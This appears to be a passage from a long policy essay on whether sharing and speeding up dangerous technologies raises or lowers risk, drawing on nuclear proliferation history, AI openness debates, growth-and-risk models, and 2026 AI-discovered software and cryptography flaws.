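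These results rest on very few events. The percentages in the top row imply about four weapons programmes begun in countries with an energy programme and eleven in the others. If Miller counts only reactors already in operation, the chance of starting a weapons programme is lower with a reactor than without one (0.17% against 0.25%), but the first figure comes from a single case, apparently Argentina. The tests could miss a real doubling of the risk. Miller admits that they are weak, but argues that the strong link most people expect should still have shown up. The second row also depends heavily on how North Korea is classified. It had a power reactor under construction for about a year before work stopped, and if it counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50% and 28.5%.

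The cases are somewhat more persuasive. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes and never sought a bomb, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys. Only five countries started an energy programme and later a weapons programme, and one of those, Iran, had suspended work on its reactor when it started to seek a bomb.

Miller's explanation is that nuclear energy programmes make a bomb easier to build but politically harder to get away with. They require regular foreign purchases, give spies and inspectors sites to watch, and make a country depend on its suppliers. In 2017, 31 countries had working programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

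Sweden originally planned for its civil nuclear programme to also provide plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for bombs would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, but these produced poorer plutonium and needed American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States kept the fuel's price low to encourage this choice. Taiwan faced a more open threat. At a 1977 meeting, most officials present said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the US controlled the fuel.

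The intelligence figures are less impressive than they look, because analysts weren't significantly more accurate when there were reactors to watch. They underestimated nuclear programmes less often but overestimated them much more often. An energy programme seems to make outsiders suspicious more than it makes them well informed, though suspicion may be enough to prevent a bomb.

A government can pursue a bomb in secret without power reactors. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that getting a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on buying a large reactor abroad. But Iraq had begun work in 1982 on magnetic enrichment, which doesn't need a reactor.

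### How both findings could be right

Fuhrmann counted agreements on nuclear power, while Miller counted countries that had begun to build power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements but never began to build a reactor. Iraq was one of them, so it counts as evidence for a link to weapons programs in Fuhrmann's data and against one in Miller's.

A small amount of help may be more dangerous than a large amount. A research reactor and a few hundred trained scientists give a country skills it could use in a weapons program, but it would lose little by angering its supplier. A country that gets half its electricity from imported fuel would lose far more. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) makes the related proposal that countries pass through a particularly dangerous period on the way to a full civil nuclear industry. If so, the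 worst policy is to share a little and then stop.

Neither study settles the question. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the factors that statistical studies had linked to proliferation and found that few explained much and even fewer helped predict which countries would seek nuclear weapons. The historical cases therefore probably deserve more weight than the size of any statistical coefficient.

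Those cases do not show that access removed the motive for a bomb. Sweden and Taiwan wanted weapons for security, which a power station does not provide. They held back partly because their suppliers could cut them off. The United States has also promised for seven decades to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, in exchange for a commitment not to build their own (Chevreuil, 2026, *Friendly Proliferation*). That promise addresses the motive directly, but Americans have been re-examining the arrangement since Donald Trump's first administration. If allies stop trusting it, the motive could return after the means have spread. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries without nuclear weapons had at some time developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities, and 15 of them had energy programmes.

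Supplier pressure works only if suppliers use it. France got its bomb before the United States had a firm policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. American companies had also lost most of the export market by 2017. Of the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide, only four were American export sales.

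### What the Soviet Union learned from the American bomb

The first group to build a technology can help others build it, even if it tries to share nothing. On 6 August 1945 everyone learned that an atomic bomb would work. German physicists interned in England at first refused to believe the news. About a week later one of them, Werner Heisenberg, gave the others a roughly correct lecture on how the bomb worked.

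That same month the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project. Officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about such an important matter, and that the Soviet Union could easily discover most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to stop leaks by making clear what former staff could and could not discuss. The report left out the most technical secrets, which General Groves considered the important ones. His critics worried more about the general outline, because it would save a rival time.

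The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, thinks the critics were more right than wrong. The report showed how large the effort had been and hinted at which methods worked and, through its omissions, which did not. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve in separating uranium, and as a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the field.

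Spies filled in some of what the report left out. They delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Two of them supplied that design independently, and the second copy reassured Soviet leaders that the first was not an American trick. The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get around Western control of uranium ore. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore, which made it slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to enrich enough uranium for a simple bomb. Its poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design, and the spies had provided the design.

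Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union vary. The historian David Holloway thought that without it the country would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. The US Energy Department's estimate is a little lower, at least 12 to 18 months. Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it removed much uncertainty. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so a saving of one to three years seems likely. None of these figures includes what the Soviet Union gained from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report, so they understate how much the American success helped.

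The Soviet Union could use all this because it already had excellent physicists. Most countries in 1945 could not have built a bomb from the same 10,000 pages.

### How a civil enrichment project supplied Khan

The Khan case began inside a lawful shared project. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together through Urenco to make reactor fuel. From 1972, A. Q. Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. His employer asked him to help translate German centrifuge documents, which gave him access to designs he had no need to see. India's nuclear test in 1974 gave Pakistan a strong motive to build its own bomb. At the end of 1975, Khan went home to Pakistan with copied designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts.

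The theft's benefit to Pakistan is harder to judge. Even with the stolen plans, Pakistan took four years longer than the average country that developed a simple centrifuge itself, but that average includes only programmes that succeeded. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* lists 18 countries that were interested in centrifuges, and only about half acquired the technology. Without the plans, Pakistan might have built a simpler centrifuge sooner, or it might never have acquired one.

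Khan's copying also had effects outside Pakistan, which estimates for that country leave out. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so one leak from a civil project eventually reached four governments. Urenco's owners had not meant to share the technology with any of them, but dividing the work among three countries and their subcontractors had increased the number of people who could steal it.

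### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Nuclear secrets mostly helped people who wanted bombs, because bomb designs didn't help cities survive an attack. In other fields, the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge which side gains more. It was written after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay replied that secrecy never works and that defenders need to study the tool, as they study software flaws.

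Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and whether they could use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they would read and understand the research and how much else they would need. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply an idea but not discover it. The Soviet Union in 1945 was near the top of that zone, and would probably have made the discoveries on its own a few years later.

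Like attackers, defenders gain from publication only if it gives them knowledge they lack and can use, but Shevlane and Dafoe add further conditions for defenders. Publication has to bring more people to work on a defence, an effective defence has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost, whereas attackers don't have to distribute anything.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also in constant supply, so attackers may well find a given one themselves. Biology is less favourable, since a paper on making a virus might not lead to a vaccine (there is still none for HIV). Locks are a simpler example of a flaw that is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key,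 and owners cannot update a lock over the internet.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software security. For example, convincing fake text exploits people's trust, which programmers can't patch. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon, because if every researcher reasoned that way, everything would be published. They argue that each researcher should instead ask which rule the whole field ought to follow.

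This framework is useful because it replaces a general argument about openness with questions that can be answered. It doesn't answer them, and the hardest is how close attackers already are to having the technology. It also covers only deliberate harm, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the other benefits of publishing can outweigh a loss of security.

### Openness and the race to build AI

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers the wider effects of sharing. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely.

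He expected openness to spread existing methods faster in the short term, because any number of people can use the same code. The long-term effect on progress is less clear. Companies may invest less in ideas that rivals can copy immediately, but openness also reduces duplicated work and legal costs. Companies also have selfish reasons to publish, since talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them. He thought a developer who was a little more open would probably speed up progress, and that faster progress in the short and medium term would do more good than harm.

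He was more worried about the period when somebody is close to building AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same code and ideas, several developers may be nearly tied. A developer who pauses for safety work may lose, so openness makes it more likely that the winner is whoever took the fewest precautions. Openness could also prevent a small group from keeping the benefits, which is close to the reason Phoenix and Treder gave for sharing. Someone who trusts the leader to share has less need of a rival project, but published code also makes one easier to build.

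Bostrom favoured selective sharing. He thought that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, but he was more doubtful about sharing source code and scientific results. He also favoured letting outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Selective sharing would reassure rivals without helping them build the technology, provided that safety research can be separated from other research. Basic AI research is hard to separate because a general method works for both harmless and harmful purposes.

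### When sharing closes the window sooner

Sharing shortens the hidden-project window if it brings defences forward by more years than it brings forward the first affordable project. Disclosing a software flaw often does this. Suppose attackers would find the flaw in two years, and the software's maker would need another year to notice the attacks and respond. Attackers then have a one-year window if the discoverer stays silent, but almost none if the discoverer tells the maker first and publishes when the fix is ready, except against people who don't install updates.

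A dangerous virus can give the opposite result. Suppose attackers would need 20 years to identify it themselves, and general defences such as cleaner indoor air will be ready in year 25. If scientists keep the virus secret, attackers have five years to use it before those defences are ready. If scientists publish now and a vaccine takes 15 years, attackers have 15 years. Protection arrives ten years earlier, but attackers learn of the virus 20 years earlier.

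With nuclear power, it mattered whether suppliers shared a product or the means of making it. Russia has long sold fuel for the reactors it exports and taken back the spent fuel, so its customers have less reason to build enrichment or reprocessing plants and less material to misuse. Russia can also stop deliveries, whereas a customer with its own enrichment plant is much harder to restrain. AI developers face a similar choice between offering a model over the internet, where they can watch for misuse and cut off access, and letting people download it, after which they cannot recall it. A nanofactory able to copy itself would also be hard to control once shared, unless its built-in restrictions held.

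Even well-designed sharing deters only some of the people who might start a secret project. It can satisfy a government that wants the benefits of a technology or fears falling behind, and it gives that government something to lose. An offer of lawful access would not have deterred Aum Shinrikyo, because the group wanted to kill people.

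## Do defences and rules keep up when progress is fast?

Stopping a group like Aum Shinrikyo takes policing, detection and defences. People who welcome fast progress argue that it brings those protections sooner and makes societies rich enough to pay for them. Critics answer that fast progress leaves too little time to develop defences and pass laws.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as war between nuclear-armed rivals, lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, so the total danger grows with time. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as switching on a new kind of machine. Many economists call it a transition risk, and it disappears once the technology is established, as Goff (2025) explains.

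Moving faster reduces a state risk, because the world spends less time in the dangerous condition. It may not reduce a step risk. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger and could even increase it, since a runner has less time to look for mines.

A hidden-project window is a state risk, because each year it stays open gives a hostile group another chance. But the window closes only when detection or defence is good enough, and progress in the dangerous technology doesn't necessarily make that happen sooner. The first success can also carry a step risk. Phoenix and Treder feared that the first country with nanotechnology weapons would be tempted to strike immediately.

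Haste can therefore reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 1% a year for 20 years, followed by a transition with a 5% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 22%. If haste halves the wait but doubles the transition risk to 10%, the total falls to about 19%. If haste halves the wait but instead raises the transition risk to 20%, the total rises to about 28%.

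### Does growth pay for safety?

The most careful case for speed is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. The paper is about catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. These are much worse than most misuse, but the same reasoning applies to any danger that builds up over time.

They start with a world in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through each level once, so getting through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk from that stretch. If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed. If it does become safe, getting there sooner improves the odds of survival. Standing still is the worst choice in this version because the hazard never goes away. The world of 1924 may have been safer than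 today's, but people who kept returning to it and living through the following decades would face the same nuclear standoffs each time, until one caused a catastrophe.

This version gives no reason to expect that technology will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard is then

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of this that they do consume. The rest goes on safety, including any output they lose because the government bans something risky. The exponent α measures how strongly new technology raises the hazard, β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it, and c is a constant.

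In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard doubles. If they consume only as much as before, x falls to one half and the hazard halves. A richer society can thus become safer without consuming less than it used to. This works only if β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than 1, so that each further cut in consumption reduces the hazard by less than the one before.

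Whether the planner spends enough on safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, because rich people then gain so little from consuming more that protecting the future becomes a better use of their money. If γ is less than 1, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and faster growth can bring it sooner.

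The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, a central estimate from economics, and begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, despite skipping a decade of danger. The planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that small changes to the formula would remove this odd result.

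### Where the growth model is weakest

The model's weakest assumption is that governments choose the best safety policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if policy is poor, the benefit of speed may shrink or reverse. The assumption is especially doubtful for hidden projects, because governments can fund detection and defence but cannot regulate a laboratory that nobody has found.

They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard is A ÷ (1 + t)², where t is time. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all of time, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If A grows with (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the hazard adds up without limit and the chance of survival is zero. Faster growth is fatal here because safety measures don't speed up with it, as in the worst cases of the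 nanotechnology example.

The model also assumes that all technology speeds up together. Suppose a hidden project becomes affordable in year 10 and defences are ready in year 20, which leaves a window of ten years without defences. If everything happens twice as fast, the window runs from year 5 to year 10 and lasts five years. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, the window runs from year 5 to year 20 and lasts 15 years. A company that rushes its own work is closer to the second case, unless its products also speed up defence.

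For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed can raise or lower the total risk. In their model, the yearly hazard rises with the pace of progress to the power of ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles the total. Good policy makes speed safer over a wider range of ζ, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a city. But protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory, and they admit that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

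The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Some readers have taken this much further. Web Smith, in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes that people outrun risk and cannot eliminate it by waiting. Yet Smith quotes the paper's warning that faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even if some growth is safer than none, today's growth could still be too fast.

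Growth and safety can also compete for the same people. In a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones, inventors work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that growth is not bad in this model, but safety may be the better use of the same inventors.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the single planner with competing firms. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. This model seems to describe AI better than one with a single wise planner, and it does not show that faster development is generally safer.

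### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. The philosopher Anders Sandberg traces the idea to ancient China in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that builds on a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and others. Sandberg writes that the followers of Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves.

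Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a harmful technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes replace it. He also suggests that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, in which case they might have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

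The order of inventions can matter even if nobody can prevent a dangerous one. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops. If that is true, refusing to build something only postpones it, but the delay is valuable if a defence arrives in the meantime. In the example with a window from year 10 to year 20, bringing the defence forward by six years leaves a window of four years. That is shorter than the window left by doubling the speed of everything, and the danger arrives no sooner.

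The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that physical limits will eventually stop growth, so reaching those limits a little sooner makes little difference to the far future. But the order in which technologies arrive could determine whether anyone reaches them.

Slowing the dangerous technology is the harder half of the policy. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when people have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because algorithms and code are so easy to share. Hidden projects are mostly a problem for technologies that are hard to ban in these ways.

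Speeding up defence doesn't require the attacker's agreement, so it works better against hidden projects than measures that do. A government can pay for sewage monitoring or better locks whatever its enemies do. But it is hard to decide what counts as protective. For example, a tool that finds flaws in software is equally useful to people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them.

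### When more effort helps attackers first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) what happens if attackers and defenders both increase their investment in the same technology. They found that in several cases greater investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is a ground invasion. If both armies are small, the attacker can look for an unguarded stretch of border. If both are large enough to cover the whole border, extra soldiers help the defender more.

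Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use the flaws they found and the defenders missed. If each side finds 10%, attackers have about 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50%, they have about 25. If each finds 90%, they have about 9 again, and at 99% they have about one.

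AI is raising the share of flaws that both attackers and defenders can find. The middle of this range is dangerous, and it is better to go through it quickly because the danger is a state risk, which grows with the time spent there. But the arithmetic depends on defenders fixing each flaw as soon as they find it and on nobody writing new ones. If repairs take months while searches take hours, attackers keep their advantage for longer. New programs also bring new flaws, so a company that releases code faster than it checks it may stay in the dangerous range.

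The pattern also depends on defenders eventually being able to guard against every attack. In principle, they can fix every flaw in a program, but they can't prepare a vaccine for every possible virus. In biology, more investment by both sides may therefore keep favouring attackers, unless defenders choose the general protections that Esvelt recommends.

### Why rules come late

David Collingridge of Aston University argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new and poorly understood, but hard to change once people depend on it. An early start eases this dilemma because regulators get a real example to study sooner, but fast development makes it worse because industries and armies come to depend on the technology before anyone has learned much from that example. This is a reason to start early and then develop gradually, as Altman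 and the later Phoenix both favoured.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies flexible. He wanted changes to come in small, reversible steps, with many separate decision-makers learning from minor mistakes. He also wanted societies to avoid technologies that do not allow this. A pathogen that spreads by itself is one example, and so is a nanofactory whose owner can copy it without limit.

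Rules sometimes come before a weapon is used. In 1995, countries agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. The Red Cross called it the first ban of this kind since the one on exploding bullets in 1868. A 1977 convention forbade the military use of weather modification, which still doesn't work well enough to be useful in war. But Sandberg notes that interest in blinding lasers seems low, and some armies have developed lasers that only dazzle. Countries can agree on a rule in advance more easily when they lose little by giving up the weapon.

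### The PHP flaws

Defenders faced a severe test in October 2026 over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers reported the flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would work out the details before websites could install a fix. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

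By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That record covers only five days, and a careful intruder might have gone unnoticed.

The patch came after someone had demonstrated the danger. Forecasting alone would not have produced it, because nobody can patch an unknown flaw. Faster research therefore helped the defence here, provided that friendly researchers found the flaws first. If a hostile group had used the same AI tools to find them and kept quiet, it could have exploited the flaws with no patch on the way.

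However, the ability to respond quickly was already in place. PHP had maintainers who could issue an emergency release, and large websites could restrict access while they installed it. Each site stayed exposed until its operators acted, so a neglected website could remain vulnerable long after the BBC was safe.

Companies have tried to get ahead of attackers by searching for vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its models for defence, and later expanded it to about 200 of them. Within weeks, participants had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. These discoveries help defenders only if someone fixes the flaws before attackers find them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter that urged organisations to use this "defenders'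 window". The signatories expected AI to carry out a growing number of complicated attacks within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

### The dispute over cryptography research

A code is harder to replace than a faulty program, because every device that exchanges messages has to support the new one. Most of the codes that protect the internet depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" codes that use different mathematics.

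Working from a forecast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised three post-quantum standards in 2024, although nobody had a quantum computer able to break the old codes. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) uses this as an example of a field that prepares for its own failures.

Switching to the new codes was slower. Many organisations had been working towards a 2035 deadline. As quantum computers improved, Google warned that the world needed to be ready by 2029, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*. Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain the Go programming language, had been preparing an article that described a fairly leisurely transition, but decided that the new date made the article wrong, according to Tom's Hardware.

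AI then began to find cryptographic weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack reduced the effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. They could act so quickly because no production system relied on it, which illustrates the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology is still new and easy to change.

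The older codes are the harder problem. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical attacks on some post-quantum codes, which a group of outside cryptographers judged to be no practical threat to the current standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found other weaknesses, which they did not publish. On 2 December US security agencies urged government and industry to move to post-quantum codes faster. The next day Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used older method, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

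The US National Security Agency (NSA) had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report described in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The request seems to have been narrower than a complete halt, since HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency asked them to confine such work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. A British security official confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

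On 4 December Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supported careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers come to trust a code because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less testing would leave everyone less sure which codes are safe.

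OpenAI and Anthropic cited that argument in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause, but said they would move their own systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, a change they had previously expected to take several years.

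Goldwasser's argument is strong if rivals are close behind, because a pause would not fix the weak codes and a hostile laboratory could find the same mathematics. The argument is weaker if the American companies are well ahead, because spies may then be able to steal knowledge years before a rival would have discovered it. The NSA's request makes more sense in that case. But a pause would help only if organisations used the extra time to replace their codes, and the recent discoveries seem to have sped up that work more than earlier warnings did.

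Despite their disagreement over a "pause", both sides want a faster move to new codes and limited access to the most dangerous findings. They disagree about how many people should keep looking for weaknesses and how closely the government should supervise them. The outside cryptographers had asked for more openness, urging AI companies to tell other researchers which attacks the companies had tried and which codes had resisted, since a failed attack is useful evidence for defenders.

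In this case, cryptographers acted on a forecast and designed the new codes years before they were needed. Organisations set distant deadlines for adopting them, and most did not act early, though some hurried once there was evidence of real weaknesses. They could respond quickly because the designs already existed in 2026. Developing replacements after the weaknesses were discovered would have taken years.

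The outside cryptographers also recommended building systems whose codes can be swapped quickly if one fails, and combining codes based on different mathematics. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep technology flexible, and it prepares for attacks that nobody has predicted. But it cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, because breaking the old codes will reveal them even if every computer has switched to new codes by then.

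## Does fear of a rival's secret project increase the danger?

Goldwasser opposed slowing cryptography research partly because rivals might make the same discoveries. Much of the case for speed rests on a stronger fear, that a rival is already doing the work in secret. The United States acted on this fear when it built the atomic bomb and, later, long-range missiles. Both times, the rival decided against the project Americans feared, and the United States took years to find out.

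### The German bomb

Fear of a German bomb was sensible in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission the previous December, the physicist Werner Heisenberg had stayed in Germany, and the German army started a uranium project that September. A month earlier, Albert Einstein had signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which said that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

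In explaining the origins of the Manhattan Project, historians give less weight to that letter than to the MAUD report, a British study of 1941 that concluded a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The letter, which popular accounts often present as leading directly to the project, had produced only a committee and a little money. Roosevelt approved a serious effort on 9 October 1941, after his science adviser told him about the British findings.

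Germany, by contrast, decided in 1942 not to pursue a bomb. Early that year the army concluded that fission would not affect the war and gave up control of most of the research. In June the physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later wrote that he abandoned the bomb project that autumn, after they told him it would take three or four years. Some accounts date the decision to the June meeting, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* puts it at the end of the year. German scientists continued modest research, mainly on reactors, but never had an industrial programme.

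So Roosevelt made his decision before Germany made its own. The Americans were wrong mainly about what happened afterwards, and they had only fragments of evidence. According to Preston (2017), the Allies learned that there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. But Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that Britain knew by the summer of 1942 that the German work was still experimental, and that the western Allies did not share the information. A senior Norwegian at the plant that made heavy water, which the Germans wanted for a reactor, had reported that all of it went to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. That report fits a small research effort, but it could not rule out a separate uranium plant that needed no heavy water.

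Better evidence came in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. General Groves had sent the mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, to follow the Allied armies and find out what the Germans had done. At about the same time, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. The others kept working, and the United States used the bomb against Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

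Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable, since even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb justified spending a great deal of money to prevent it. Fear of a German bomb was a weaker reason for the same haste in 1945, although by then officials had other reasons, including the war with Japan and worries about the Soviet Union.

How much harm the mistake did is a matter of guesswork. At its peak the project took about 0.4% of American national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Some critics of technology races think it brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. That may be an overestimate, because British and Soviet physicists also knew that a bomb was possible. It is also unclear whether a later bomb would have been safer. It might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control it would perhaps have been easier,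 or two hostile superpowers might have built one at almost the same time.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. A month later an expert panel warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Without those bombers the United States could not have retaliated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled secret estimates that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly by 1959.

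Khrushchev was bluffing about the size of the Soviet missile force. In 1958 the Soviet government had decided against building its first ICBM in large numbers. Ellsberg remembered a 1961 American estimate that the Soviets had four missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from that September was higher, at 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but it still put the United States well ahead.

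Ellsberg came to doubt that Soviet leaders had ever wanted to conquer the world, since they had passed up their one chance of a disarming first strike. Historians attribute this to the flaws of the first Soviet ICBM. It was enormous and expensive, took hours to prepare and stood on exposed launch pads, so it made sense to wait for a better one. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. Its restraint with ICBMs is good evidence that it was not planning a surprise attack on the United States in those years, but weak evidence of peaceful intentions in general.

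Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding ICBMs ready for use, but they had covered too little of the country to settle the question. He would not reveal the flights to answer his critics. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and within about a year the official estimates no longer showed a gap.

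Some haste was still justified, because the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and the United States did not fly one over its full range until November 1958. Dispersing the bombers and putting missiles on submarines made sense whatever the Soviet Union had, because a force that can survive a surprise attack removes the reason to launch one. The case for mass-producing ICBMs was much weaker, yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965 and built nearly all of them after learning it was ahead.

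The American build-up created a real gap for the Soviet Union to worry about. In October 1961 an American official announced how far behind the Soviets were. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to close the gap cheaply.

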